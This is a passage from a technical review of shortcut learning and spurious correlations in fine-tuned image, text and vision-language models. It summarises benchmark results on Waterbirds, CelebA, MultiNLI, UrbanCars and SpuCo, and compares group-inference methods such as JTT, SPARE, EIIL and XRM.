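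A negation or a group name is such a cue, so the model may start using it earlier in fine-tuning than a probe on averaged activations would suggest. Extractability avoids some of this problem because Lovering and colleagues trained the whole model when they measured MDL. Their measure in effect tests how quickly the model learns each feature in isolation during fine-tuning, and it takes far more compute than a linear probe.

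Two other results limit how precisely any strength score can predict behaviour. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every input. For some pairs of features, the one the model learned also changed when the correlation was reversed. A model trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones learned mood, but a model trained on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones learned confidence. The experimenter used AI tools for much of the coding and thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

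### Larger decoder models

Most of the earlier experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, which have at most a few hundred million parameters. Today's large models are decoders, which generate text one token at a time, and there is less evidence on which features they learn to use during fine-tuning.

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples, each with two numbers and an answer that fitted two rules equally well: add 2 to the first number, or subtract 2 from the second. They then tested the model on pairs such as 17 and 5, for which the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model's answers followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

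The model could learn either rule, and neither is more "meaningful" than the other, so the test shows what happens when the rules don't clearly differ in difficulty. Gao and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the correct answer when the prompt described the intended rule and penalised it when the prompt described the other. Accuracy on the intended rule rose to at least 96% with the same 200 examples and no description in the test prompts. Adding the description to each training prompt without this term had much less effect, with accuracies between 37% and 56%.

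In a second task, which is closer to a real shortcut, the same model chose among five diagnoses for invented patients. Some training cases included an early suggestion that was right 70% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 65.8% on cases without a suggestion and 37.0% on cases with a misleading one. The suggestion contained no clinical evidence, so the drop shows that an eight-billion-parameter model still relies on an easy cue. But the model may have tended to follow such suggestions before fine-tuning, in which case fine-tuning only failed to correct that tendency.

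Larger models aren't clearly less affected by spurious features. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) covers Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one instruction-following task, the models learned from pairs of better and worse answers. When the share of training data with the spurious feature rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell from 37.4% to 35.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 40.4% to 37.2% for the 8-billion and from 42.4% to 38.2% for the 70-billion.

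## Does more or different pretraining remove the shortcut?

Enough pretraining might make shortcuts harmless if it can strengthen the core feature so that the network learns it before the shortcut. Pretraining comes fairly close to this on Waterbirds but barely helps on CelebA. It can also give a network shortcuts that the new training data don't contain.

Nearly all the evidence concerns what a model relies on after training. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tracked worst-group accuracy during training in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, but their curves don't show which feature a network used first.

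### A sweep over architectures and pretraining

Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA with ERM. The models ranged from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to ConvNeXt, a recent one, and vision transformers. Some were pretrained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories and others on a version with about 22,000.

On Waterbirds, a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% with its own last layer, compared with 68.9% for the usual ResNet-50. Another team had reported 89.3% for a vision transformer, but Izmailov and colleagues found no general difference between transformers and convolutional networks. The larger ImageNet already includes many of the Waterbirds species, so the ConvNeXt's score is weak evidence of how it would do on tasks that pretraining doesn't cover.

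On CelebA, the highest worst-group accuracy among the 78 models was only 51%, from a ResNet-101 pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. A ConvNeXt XLarge had higher average accuracy (96.2% against 95.45%) but lower worst-group accuracy. Among the models with the best average accuracy, worst-group accuracy stayed between 40% and 50% and hardly depended on the average. The test set has only about 180 blond men, so a worst-group accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost four points, and the best of 78 scores is probably slightly inflated by chance.

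Izmailov and colleagues trained every model on a given dataset with the same settings, and they warn that these suited some of the transformers badly. Kirichenko and colleagues raised a single ResNet-50's score on Waterbirds from 24% to 76% by changing such settings, so a low score in Izmailov's sweep may reflect tuning more than pretraining.

They also compared five starting points for a ResNet-50: random weights, ImageNet pretraining with labels, and three methods that use ImageNet images without labels (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). Pretraining with labels worked best, and the label-free methods came close. Random weights did badly on Waterbirds and on satellite images but much less badly on CelebA. So the benefit doesn't depend on category labels in pretraining, although all four pretraining methods used the same images.

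The results on text are more encouraging. On MultiNLI, BERT-Base had a worst-group accuracy of 26.0% when trained from random weights and 66.1% after pretraining on English books and Wikipedia. Pretraining on Wikipedia in many languages gave 62.1%. BERT-Large reached 70.6% and DeBERTa-Large 81.2%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 33 points without pretraining to 16 for BERT-Base and 9 for DeBERTa-Large. This agrees with the RoBERTa experiments, in which models pretrained on more text needed fewer counterexamples.

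### Larger models and class balance

The three MultiNLI classes are about equally common, whereas non-blond people outnumber blond people in CelebA by 5.7 to 1. LaBonte and colleagues tested whether this kind of class imbalance, which is separate from any shortcut, hides the benefit of larger models.

The paper compared three ways of balancing the classes, none of which needs group labels. Subsetting discards examples from the larger class until the classes are the same size. Upsampling keeps every example but draws from the smaller class more often, and upweighting multiplies the smaller class's loss instead. Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average, and both behaved very differently from subsetting in practice.

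On CelebA, upsampling and upweighting led to the same late collapse in worst-group accuracy that Izmailov and colleagues had seen with balanced sampling. LaBonte and colleagues think the network overfits the 1,387 blond men, whose images are repeated many times during training. Subsetting avoids the repetition and raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9% of the training set. On Waterbirds, however, subsetting does harm because it removes about 70% of the landbirds, which cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Combining subsetting and upsampling, by first discarding some of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one, worked best on Waterbirds.

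Among fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy if the balancing method suited the dataset. The gains reached 12 points among models that fitted every training example and 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse, most clearly on the toxicity dataset CivilComments. ResNets on CelebA were an exception, because balancing raised their accuracy but larger ones did no better than smaller ones.

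These experiments varied model size within a family while keeping the pretraining data the same, so they are evidence about bigger models and only indirectly about more pretraining.

A ConvNeXt-V2 with subsetting reached 74.1% on CelebA, far above anything in the sweep. Subsetting discards non-blond people at random, which doesn't weaken the link between gender and hair colour. In the full training set, the odds of being blond are about 15 times as high for women as for men. Subsetting multiplies both odds by 5.7, so the ratio stays the same. The improvement therefore came from making the "blond" label less rare, and much of the apparent reliance on gender behind the sweep's 51% is probably a tendency to avoid predicting a rare label.

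### Shortcuts that come from pretraining

A clean dataset for fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a clean model. Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LEVI*, state the reason as a lemma that they credit to Xue and colleagues (2023). Take a linear model with two inputs, a spurious feature x₁ and a useful feature x₂, and inherited weights w₁ and w₂. Its output is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

For the logistic loss, the gradient on w₁ is the prediction error multiplied by x₁. If x₁ is zero in every fine-tuning example, the gradient is also zero, and w₁ keeps its pretrained value no matter how long training lasts.

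Suppose a model starts with a weight of 3 on the background and 0.5 on the bird, and we fine-tune it on birds against plain grey, where the background input is 0. The bird weight rises to 2 and the background weight stays at 3. The model now classifies every training picture correctly, but for a waterbird (+1) on land (−1), its output is 2 − 3 = −1, so it predicts "landbird".

"Clean" here means that the background feature is absent from the training pictures, as the lemma requires. If backgrounds appear but are uncorrelated with the bird, fine-tuning does correct the background weight. With a background weight of 3 and a bird weight of 2, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.73 when bird and background disagree and 0.007 when they agree. The disagreeing pictures therefore push the background weight down about 100 times as hard as the agreeing pictures push it up.

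Feature distortion had the same cause, but here the direction that fine-tuning leaves in place is harmful. Roh and colleagues add that a model can combine shortcuts from pretraining with shortcuts from its new training set. A duck classifier might learn to rely on backgrounds from the first and white feathers from the second, and so do worse on unusual ducks than either the pretrained model or one trained from scratch. They saw this pattern when they fine-tuned a language model to recommend films and products and tested it on 20 kinds of changed data, though those tests don't establish that shortcuts caused it.

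In practice, fine-tuning usually starts with a new last layer, so a shortcut from pretraining can survive only in the features from earlier layers. Salman, Jain and colleagues tested whether it does in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022). They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset, and adapted it to other tasks whose training pictures contained no yellow squares. They then added the square to test pictures that the adapted network had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong.

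With frozen features and a new last layer, the square caused errors in every target task Salman and colleagues tried. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect without removing it. The number of ImageNet pictures that had contained the square made no consistent difference. When they repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with other architectures, the frozen networks were again vulnerable, but the fully fine-tuned ones were less affected by the square than the ResNet-18 had been. The evidence that the shortcut carries over from pretraining is therefore strong for frozen features and weaker for full fine-tuning.

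They also tried to remove the shortcut by adding yellow squares to the new training set at random, so that the squares did not predict the label. This worked with full fine-tuning but not when they trained only the last layer, presumably because a single unit can respond to both dogs and yellow squares, so a linear layer that uses the unit to detect dogs also responds to the squares.

More natural shortcuts also survived:

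- They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs where people appeared only with dogs, then fine-tuned it on photographs without people. The presence of a person still affected its answers, with frozen features and with full fine-tuning.
- They trained another network to tell old faces from young ones on data with mostly old men and young women. It still associated men with age after fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young men and women. Unlike with the yellow square, full fine-tuning on balanced data did not solve the problem.
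- An unmodified ImageNet network associates yellow circles with tennis balls and a mesh pattern with chain-link fences. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has neither category, adding these patterns to test pictures still pushed its answers towards particular classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were unaffected.

In the last case, pretraining clearly created the problem. Salman and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results don't show when during fine-tuning the predictions began to depend on the inherited feature. If "learned first" means decodable first, though, such a shortcut comes before any feature that fine-tuning has to build. If the new training set doesn't contain the shortcut, it causes no training errors, and the third meaning of "learned first" doesn't apply.

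### An audit of 194 vision-language models

In CLIP and similar models, one network encodes a picture, another encodes its caption, and training brings the encodings of matching pairs closer together. In zero-shot classification, the model classifies a new picture without fine-tuning by picking the closest of several descriptions, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". These tests show which shortcuts remain after pretraining, but they can't show a learning order because there is no fine-tuning.

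*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) tested 194 public models, with up to 3.6 billion parameters, on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars picture shows a city or country car. It contains two shortcuts at once, a city or country background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow.

| July 2026 | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
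|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change from a larger model, other things equal | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

The last row comes from 26 comparisons in which only the size of the model changed. Despite the drop of 4.2 points, the effect of size seems erratic more than harmful. On UrbanCars, the score rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, often by a lot. One family scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4% as its models grew.

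Model size correlated more strongly with performance on pictures where both shortcuts matched the car (0.52) than on pictures where neither did (0.16). For the amount of training data, the two correlations were almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models get better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context matches the car.

They also argue that careful selection of training data matters. Models trained on one curated set of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for an unfiltered set of similar size. They attribute the difference to curation alone, but the comparison doesn't establish this because the two averages cover different architectures. Their results include a closer comparison, between a filtered and an unfiltered set drawn from the same pool at the one-billion scale. Models trained on the filtered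 set did far better on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%), but both groups of models averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars.

The wording of the descriptions affects all these scores. With 80 different templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) used other descriptions and reported 87.2% on UrbanCars for a large CLIP model from OpenAI, higher than any model in the 2026 audit. Larger models had a clearer advantage in *From What to How* (2025), where they were consistently better than smaller CLIP models at separating real members of an ImageNet class from pictures that share only a misleading cue.

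The best zero-shot result on CelebA in the audit was 89.2%, compared with 51% for the best fine-tuned model in the 2022 sweep. The models differ in many ways, but the zero-shot one had not been fine-tuned on CelebA, which has few blond men. This again suggests that the low fine-tuned scores are due more to the task's training data than to a failure to represent hair colour.

### Does CLIP rely on backgrounds?

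Early zero-shot tests on Waterbirds suggested that more or different pretraining removes the shortcut. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. A modified model trained on 12 million image-text pairs instead of 400 million was less sensitive to the background.

CLIP nevertheless had a reputation for resisting shortcuts. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers had usually designed the tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers, which CLIP may not share. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, divides photographs of 45 kinds of animal into those with a typical background, such as a polar bear on snow, and those with an unusual one, such as a polar bear on dirt. Many kinds of CLIP model did worse on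 the unusual backgrounds, while ImageNet classifiers were much less affected. Wang and colleagues also argue from theory that CLIP's training objective gives no extra protection against shortcuts, although they found that larger models and better data helped.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, argue that the accuracy gap reflects more than reliance on the background. The photographs with unusual backgrounds also differ in viewpoint, scale and pose, and some animals are hard to tell apart. To separate these causes, they divided each picture into regions, hid one region at a time from CLIP, and recorded how much the match with the predicted label fell. They attributed an error to the background if the regions that mattered most lay there.

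CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the typical photographs and 46.6% of the unusual ones, a gap of 14.5 percentage points. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the errors on typical photographs and 7.3% on unusual ones, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each set. By this count, the background explains only one or two points of the gap. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

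This count probably understates the background's role. When two animals look almost alike, the background can decide the answer even though most of the evidence comes from the animal. Agarwal and colleagues would attribute any resulting error to fine-grained confusion.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the background's effect more directly by cutting out the animal, placing it on grey and enlarging it. CLIP's gap between the two sets fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. Backgrounds may account for up to 6.5 points of the original gap, somewhat less than half, though enlarging the animal also removed differences in scale. The remaining 8.5 points support Agarwal and colleagues' claim that one set is harder for other reasons.

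CounterAnimal is a poor measure of how much CLIP relies on backgrounds, but the reliance is real and varies greatly between classes. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 different scenes each, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editing could have damaged the objects, but people who checked the images for the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* rated how well the objects were preserved at 4.86 out of 5.

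### Shortcuts in models that answer questions

Models that answer questions about pictures have seen still more varied data, and nobody can list the correlations in it. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started from a model's mistakes. They collected 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong on existing tests, then used GPT-4o and human reviewers to pick out errors caused by a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. They generated pictures with and without each cue and kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 points.

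In June 2025, none of 15 models scored above 37.9% on the 124 original photographs, although guessing would give 40.7%. GPT-4o scored 15.3%. These scores overstate how badly the models do, because the test included only photographs that GPT-4o had failed on. The generated pictures with the misleading cue are a fairer test. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on them, scoring 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Newer models have since replaced all 15, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

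Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its score on the photographs from 16.1% to 41.9%, which suggests that it could often identify the right answer but had relied on the cue. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model, was fine-tuned on generated pictures of some shortcuts, its score on other shortcuts rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. However, the held-out set had only about 25 questions, and the model's overall performance fell by 14%, apparently because some of the cues it had learned to discount were useful elsewhere.

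## Can a pretrained model's mistakes still reveal the minority groups?

Mistakes reveal minority groups when a network makes them much more often on minority examples than on majority ones. Pretraining can lower both error rates. A stronger core feature reduces mistakes on minority images, which weakens the signal, but good features also reduce mistakes on majority images, which removes noise. The benchmarks show both effects.

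### Just Train Twice, step by step

Liu and colleagues kept Just Train Twice (JTT) close to ordinary training. On Waterbirds it works like this:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained network with ERM for a limited number of epochs. This is the identification model.
2. Run it on the training images and put every image it misclassifies in the error set.
3. Build a larger training set that repeats each image in the error set many times and includes every other image once.
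4. Train a second network on this larger set with ERM. This is the final classifier.

JTT's most important settings are the number of epochs in step 1 and the number of repeats in step 3. Liu and colleagues chose them by running the procedure with many values and keeping the final network with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. JTT therefore needs group labels for the validation images, though not for the training images. With this tuning, it reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6% for ERM. When they tuned it for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy was only 62.5%.

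The labelled set can be small. The result was 86.9% with 119 validation images but fell to 76.0% with half as many. The best identification models had trained for 40 to 60 epochs.

### Two invented error sets

The Waterbirds training set has 240 minority images and 4,555 majority images. Suppose model A relies heavily on the background and model B mostly on the bird. Recall is the share of minority images that are in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the minority.

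| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minority images misclassified | 60% (144) | 10% (24) |
| Majority images misclassified | 2% (91) | 1% (46) |
| Size of error set | 235 | 70 |
| Recall | 60% | 10% |
| Precision | 61% | 34% |
| Minority share of the training data after 50 repeats | 45% | 17% |

Model B is a better classifier but a worse identification model, because its error set misses 216 of the 240 minority images. The error set still has about seven times the normal share of minority images, so the model looks usable if judged by precision alone. But when the error set is repeated 50 times, the 24 minority images in it make up 85% of the minority examples that the second network sees, and a large network can memorise 24 images.

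More repeats can't fix this, because they only bring the minority share of the training data closer to the precision of the error set. With model B, that share can never exceed 34%. There are 19 times as many majority images as minority images, so for the minority to make up half of an error set, the network's error rate on minority images has to be 19 times its error rate on majority images. That ratio is 30 for model A and 10 for model B.

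### What the real error set contains

Liu and colleagues report how much more common each Waterbirds group was in their error set than in the training data. These figures and the group sizes imply an error set of about 257 images, with roughly the following breakdown.

| Group | Type | Share misclassified | Images in error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | minority | 88% | 49 |
| Landbird on water | minority | 37% | 69 |
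| Waterbird on water | majority | 13% | 136 |
| Landbird on land | majority | 0.1% | 4 |

This identification model started from ImageNet weights, and its mistakes still reveal the minority groups. Within each class, it misclassified birds on the unusual background far more often than birds on the usual one. Its mistakes include about half of all the minority images, and these images make up a little under half of its mistakes.

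The largest group in the error set, however, is waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network misclassifies them because waterbirds are rare. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while swapping every image in the error set for a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. So JTT benefits more from the mix of groups in the error set than from the particular images, and part of its success comes from making waterbirds less rare.

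On CelebA, JTT seems mostly to repeat blond people in general. The error set contains 95% of the blond men, but they make up only 9.4% of it. Roughly three quarters of it are blond women, who belong to the majority. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1%, and much of that gain probably comes from this repetition, which fits the large effect of class balancing in the experiments of LaBonte and colleagues. On MultiNLI, where the model is a pretrained language model, the worst group was only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and JTT raised worst-group accuracy by less than five points.

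Another of their experiments suggests what happens when the identification model has learned the core feature too well. During the second stage, they replaced the error set with the current mistakes of the second network, which was learning to rely on the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50 epochs but 77.1% when they updated it every 10.

### Using losses or early outputs instead

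Learning from Failure (LfF), a method from 2020, trains both networks at the same time. It makes the first one more biased by changing the loss. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the new loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. This multiplies each example's usual gradient by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already gets right. The second network then gives each example the weight

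loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network)

If the second network still gives every image p = 0.5, a minority image with p = 0.1 in the first network gets a weight of 0.77, and a majority image with p = 0.95 gets 0.07. The altered loss strengthens whatever the first network learns early. If pretraining causes it to learn the bird first, LfF produces a network biased towards the bird, and its high-loss examples are simply images whose birds are hard to classify.

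EIIL (Environment Inference for Invariant Learning) starts from a trained ERM model and searches for a split of the training data into groups that would each benefit from a different adjustment to the model's outputs. Making the outputs larger helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong, so in a two-class task the split should roughly separate the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong, with confident predictions counting for more. EIIL then trains a new network with group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

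SPARE, the method of Yang and colleagues, infers groups from a network's outputs rather than its mistakes. It stops the first network very early, clusters the outputs within each class, and then samples examples from small clusters more often. The method relies on outputs separating early in training, which they proved for two-layer networks. In their experiments with ImageNet weights, SPARE inferred the groups after two epochs on Waterbirds and after one on CelebA.

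### Waterbirds with and without pretraining

In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) reimplemented these methods in a common benchmark, SpuCo, and ran them on Waterbirds, starting from both ImageNet and random weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last two methods use the true group labels of the training images, and group balancing draws equally from each group.

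| Method | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, best version | 80.1% | 23.5% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 15.7% |
| EIIL | 83.5% | 45.5% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 50.6% |
| Group DRO, true labels | 85.7% | 50.7% |
| Group balancing, true labels | 88.1% | 50.6% |

When networks are trained from scratch, even the methods that know every image's group score about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the small training set, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, and to the difficulty of telling the birds apart. The from-scratch column therefore reflects how little the networks learned about birds, not which feature they learned first, so the table doesn't support concluding either that group inference depends on pretraining or that pretraining leaves the learning order intact. If anything, JTT should have had its best chance with training from scratch, since a network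 that never learns to recognize the birds has little to rely on except the background.

JTT looks less effective in the pretrained column than in the original results. ERM with data augmentation and early stopping reached 80.1%, and JTT added three points, which is less than JTT's standard deviation of 3.5 points across runs.

SPARE's lead over JTT comes only partly from better groups. Yang and colleagues trained networks on SPARE's groups with JTT's repetition scheme and got 86.2%. Better groups therefore seem to account for about three of the 8.5 points between the two methods, and SPARE's way of sampling for the rest. The sampling also explains how SPARE can beat group DRO with true labels.

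### A dataset that networks can learn from scratch

Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoAnimals to avoid the problem with Waterbirds. It has 42,000 ImageNet photographs in four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The shortcuts are land or water backgrounds for the birds and indoor or outdoor backgrounds for the dogs, and majority images outnumber minority ones by 20 to 1. In the benchmark paper, they trained a ResNet-18 on it from scratch. In a follow-up study, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with CLIP weights, because a network pretrained on ImageNet might already have seen the photographs.

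| Worst-group accuracy on SpuCoAnimals | From scratch | CLIP weights |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.5% | 39.0% |
| JTT | 11.8% | 57.4% |
| EIIL | 12.9% | 64.9% |
| SPARE | 31.2% | 61.6% |
| Group balancing, true labels | 41.1% | 69.9% |

True group labels add about 31 points in both columns, so the methods' shares of that gain can be compared here. From scratch, JTT achieves 7% of the gain and EIIL 11%. With CLIP weights, JTT achieves 60% and EIIL 84%. SPARE achieves around 70% in both cases. JTT and EIIL, which depend on the model's mistakes, worked much better with pretraining, whereas one would expect them to work worse if pretraining simply removed the shortcut phase.

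A likely reason is that the network trained from scratch made too many other mistakes. It misclassified between 10% and 21% of the test images in each majority group. If its training errors were similar, the error set would contain about 1,700 minority images and 6,600 majority ones, giving a recall of 84% but a precision of only 20%. A pretrained network makes fewer mistakes on majority images, so a larger share of its errors are due to the shortcut. The two studies also used different architectures and validation sets, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

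### Overlap between inferred and true minorities

Final accuracy depends on both the quality of the inferred groups and the quality of the second stage, so Qiu and colleagues paused the first network after each epoch and compared the inferred minority directly with the true one. They used the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either, and a containment score, which is the same as precision. The Jaccard score is 0.44 for model A above, 0.08 for model B, and about 0.31 for Liu and colleagues' error set.

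They report that JTT and SPARE identified the minority well on the parity task and on similar datasets, which they say include Waterbirds. In all of these, the shortcut is much easier to learn than the core feature. They then made two harder datasets. One was a staircase task with a degree-10 shortcut and a degree-14 core feature, and the other was a Dominoes task of telling cats from dogs, with a picture of a truck or a car as the shortcut. On both, the best Jaccard score at any epoch was below 0.5.

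Repeating the examples inferred to be in the minority did not improve worst-group accuracy on these datasets, and the complete debiasing methods lowered core correlation. On the hard staircase, core correlation was 0.56 with ordinary training and no higher than 0.28 with any of the four debiasing methods. On the hard Dominoes task, it was 0.38 with ordinary training and at most 0.15 with the others. When a method misidentifies the minority, the second network trains on distorted data and does worse than it would have if the method had made no guess.

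The overlap scores were also poor on all the real datasets Qiu and colleagues tested. For MultiNLI and CivilComments, they point to the problems described earlier, which are doubtful labels and shortcuts that are part of a sentence's meaning.

### Fast and slow shortcuts in a pretrained network

The most controlled evidence on learning speed comes from SpuCoSun, a dataset from Joshi and colleagues' follow-up study. Networks learn to recognise four kinds of scene, such as residential or recreational, and the shortcut is an object that an image generator adds to each picture. In the fast version, each class is paired with one kind of object, such as a golf ball. In the slow version, each class is paired with three kinds, such as a basketball, a golf ball and a tennis ball, so the shortcut takes longer to learn. The pictures are otherwise identical, 98.5% of each class has the matching object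 in both versions, and every network starts from the same CLIP weights.

| Worst-group accuracy on SpuCoSun | Fast shortcut | Slow shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing, true labels | 64.4% | 69.9% |

The slow shortcut harms ERM less but is harder for JTT and SPARE to detect. Joshi and colleagues explain that a network that learns the shortcut slowly relies partly on the core feature even early in training. They found that JTT and SPARE then mistook more minority examples for majority ones. A strong pretrained core feature should have the same effect.

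Unlike JTT and SPARE, EIIL scored slightly higher with the slow shortcut. But group balancing, which uses the true group labels, improved by 5.5 points, so EIIL still fell behind it, though by much less than the other two. EIIL went from level with group balancing to four points behind, JTT from one point behind to 14, and SPARE from two points ahead to nearly eight behind.

The SpuCo benchmark shows that JTT can fail when ERM has largely avoided the shortcut. In a digit task with coloured patches, Joshi and colleagues made the colour harder to learn by letting the patch vary more in position. ERM then reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.4%, while JTT averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 44 points between runs. These were small networks trained from scratch, but the risk is the same for a pretrained network that relies mostly on the core feature.

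### How a network can know the bird and still miss mostly minority images

Two findings about pretrained networks on Waterbirds seem to conflict. Qiu and colleagues found that the predictions correlated weakly with the background throughout fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found that the outputs after two epochs separated the groups well enough for SPARE to reach 91.6%.

The frozen-feature example from earlier shows how both can be true. The bird contributed 4 and the background 3.6, so the output was 7.6 on majority images but only 0.4 on minority ones. Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to represent all other variation between pictures. The network then misclassifies about 21% of the minority images and practically none of the majority ones. Practically all its mistakes are therefore on minority images, even though its spurious correlation is only 0.21 and a probe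 could read the bird almost perfectly.

JTT would get an error set of about 50 images, with high precision but low recall. SPARE would do much better, because outputs of 7.6 and 0.4 are easy to tell apart even though most minority images are on the correct side of zero.

If pretraining increases the bird's contribution further, to 9, the outputs become 12.6 and 5.4. As in the earlier case, the error set is empty, so JTT has no examples to upweight, but the outputs still separate the groups. The separation would be less clean in real data, because some species are harder to recognise than others, and a cluster of low outputs might contain those species instead of birds on the wrong background.

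As the core feature gets stronger, the minority groups should stop being detectable from the model's mistakes before they stop being detectable from its outputs. Models trained on Waterbirds from ImageNet weights seem to be at the stage where the background alone rarely decides the answer but still changes it in many unclear cases.

Pretraining also affects when the clusters form. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on a subset of ImageNet, they used the clusters at epoch 8, where many insects had separated out because they sat on green leaves. They note that such clusters form very early in pretrained models. This agrees with the calculation that stronger features speed up both contributions, though the comparison is across different datasets.

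### Keeping the first model on the shortcut

One response to an identification model that learns the core feature too soon is to choose a model that can't. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) takes a network pretrained without labels (self-supervision) and uses a linear classifier's predictions from its features as a stand-in for the shortcut. The final network starts from the same pretrained weights and trains with logit adjustment. In general, logit adjustment adds a bonus to the network's output during training, in favour of the label that the shortcut predicts. At λ = 0.95 the right bonus is 2.94, the output of the best shortcut-only predictor. The bonus already accounts for everything the background can explain, so the network gains nothing by relying on the background. At test time, the network runs without the bonus.

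Because the stand-in stays fixed, it can also replace group labels when choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. But the method assumes that a linear classifier on self-supervised features follows the shortcut, which may not hold. Trivedi and colleagues' linear probe mostly followed the object even when the digit predicted every training label, so it would have been a poor stand-in for the digit. Tuning based on it would also have gone wrong, and there would have been no group labels to reveal the problem.

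*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) uses mistakes to find minority groups, and tries to stop memorisation from hiding those mistakes. It trains two networks, each on a random half of the data, so every example has one network that never trained on it. If that network disagrees with the example's label, the method may change the label to the network's answer. In a two-class task, it does this with probability 2p − 1, where p is the network's confidence, so the probability is 90% at a confidence of 0.95 and 20% at 0.6. A waterbird on land is soon relabelled as a landbird, which removes evidence against the shortcut and makes both networks more biased. After training, the method puts an example in the inferred minority if either network gets its original label wrong. It divides the validation set by the same rule, so tuning needs no group labels.

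This solves the problem of the empty error set, but it doesn't help when the core feature is learned first, because the label changes reinforce whichever feature both networks rely on. If that feature is the bird, the method changes the labels of odd-looking birds.

### Comparing two datasets

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, identify the shortcut without relying on learning order, using the fact that its link with the label changes from one dataset to another while the core feature's link does not. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier on a network's features to predict the training labels, and also rewards it if the relation between its predictions and the true labels differs in a second, comparison dataset.

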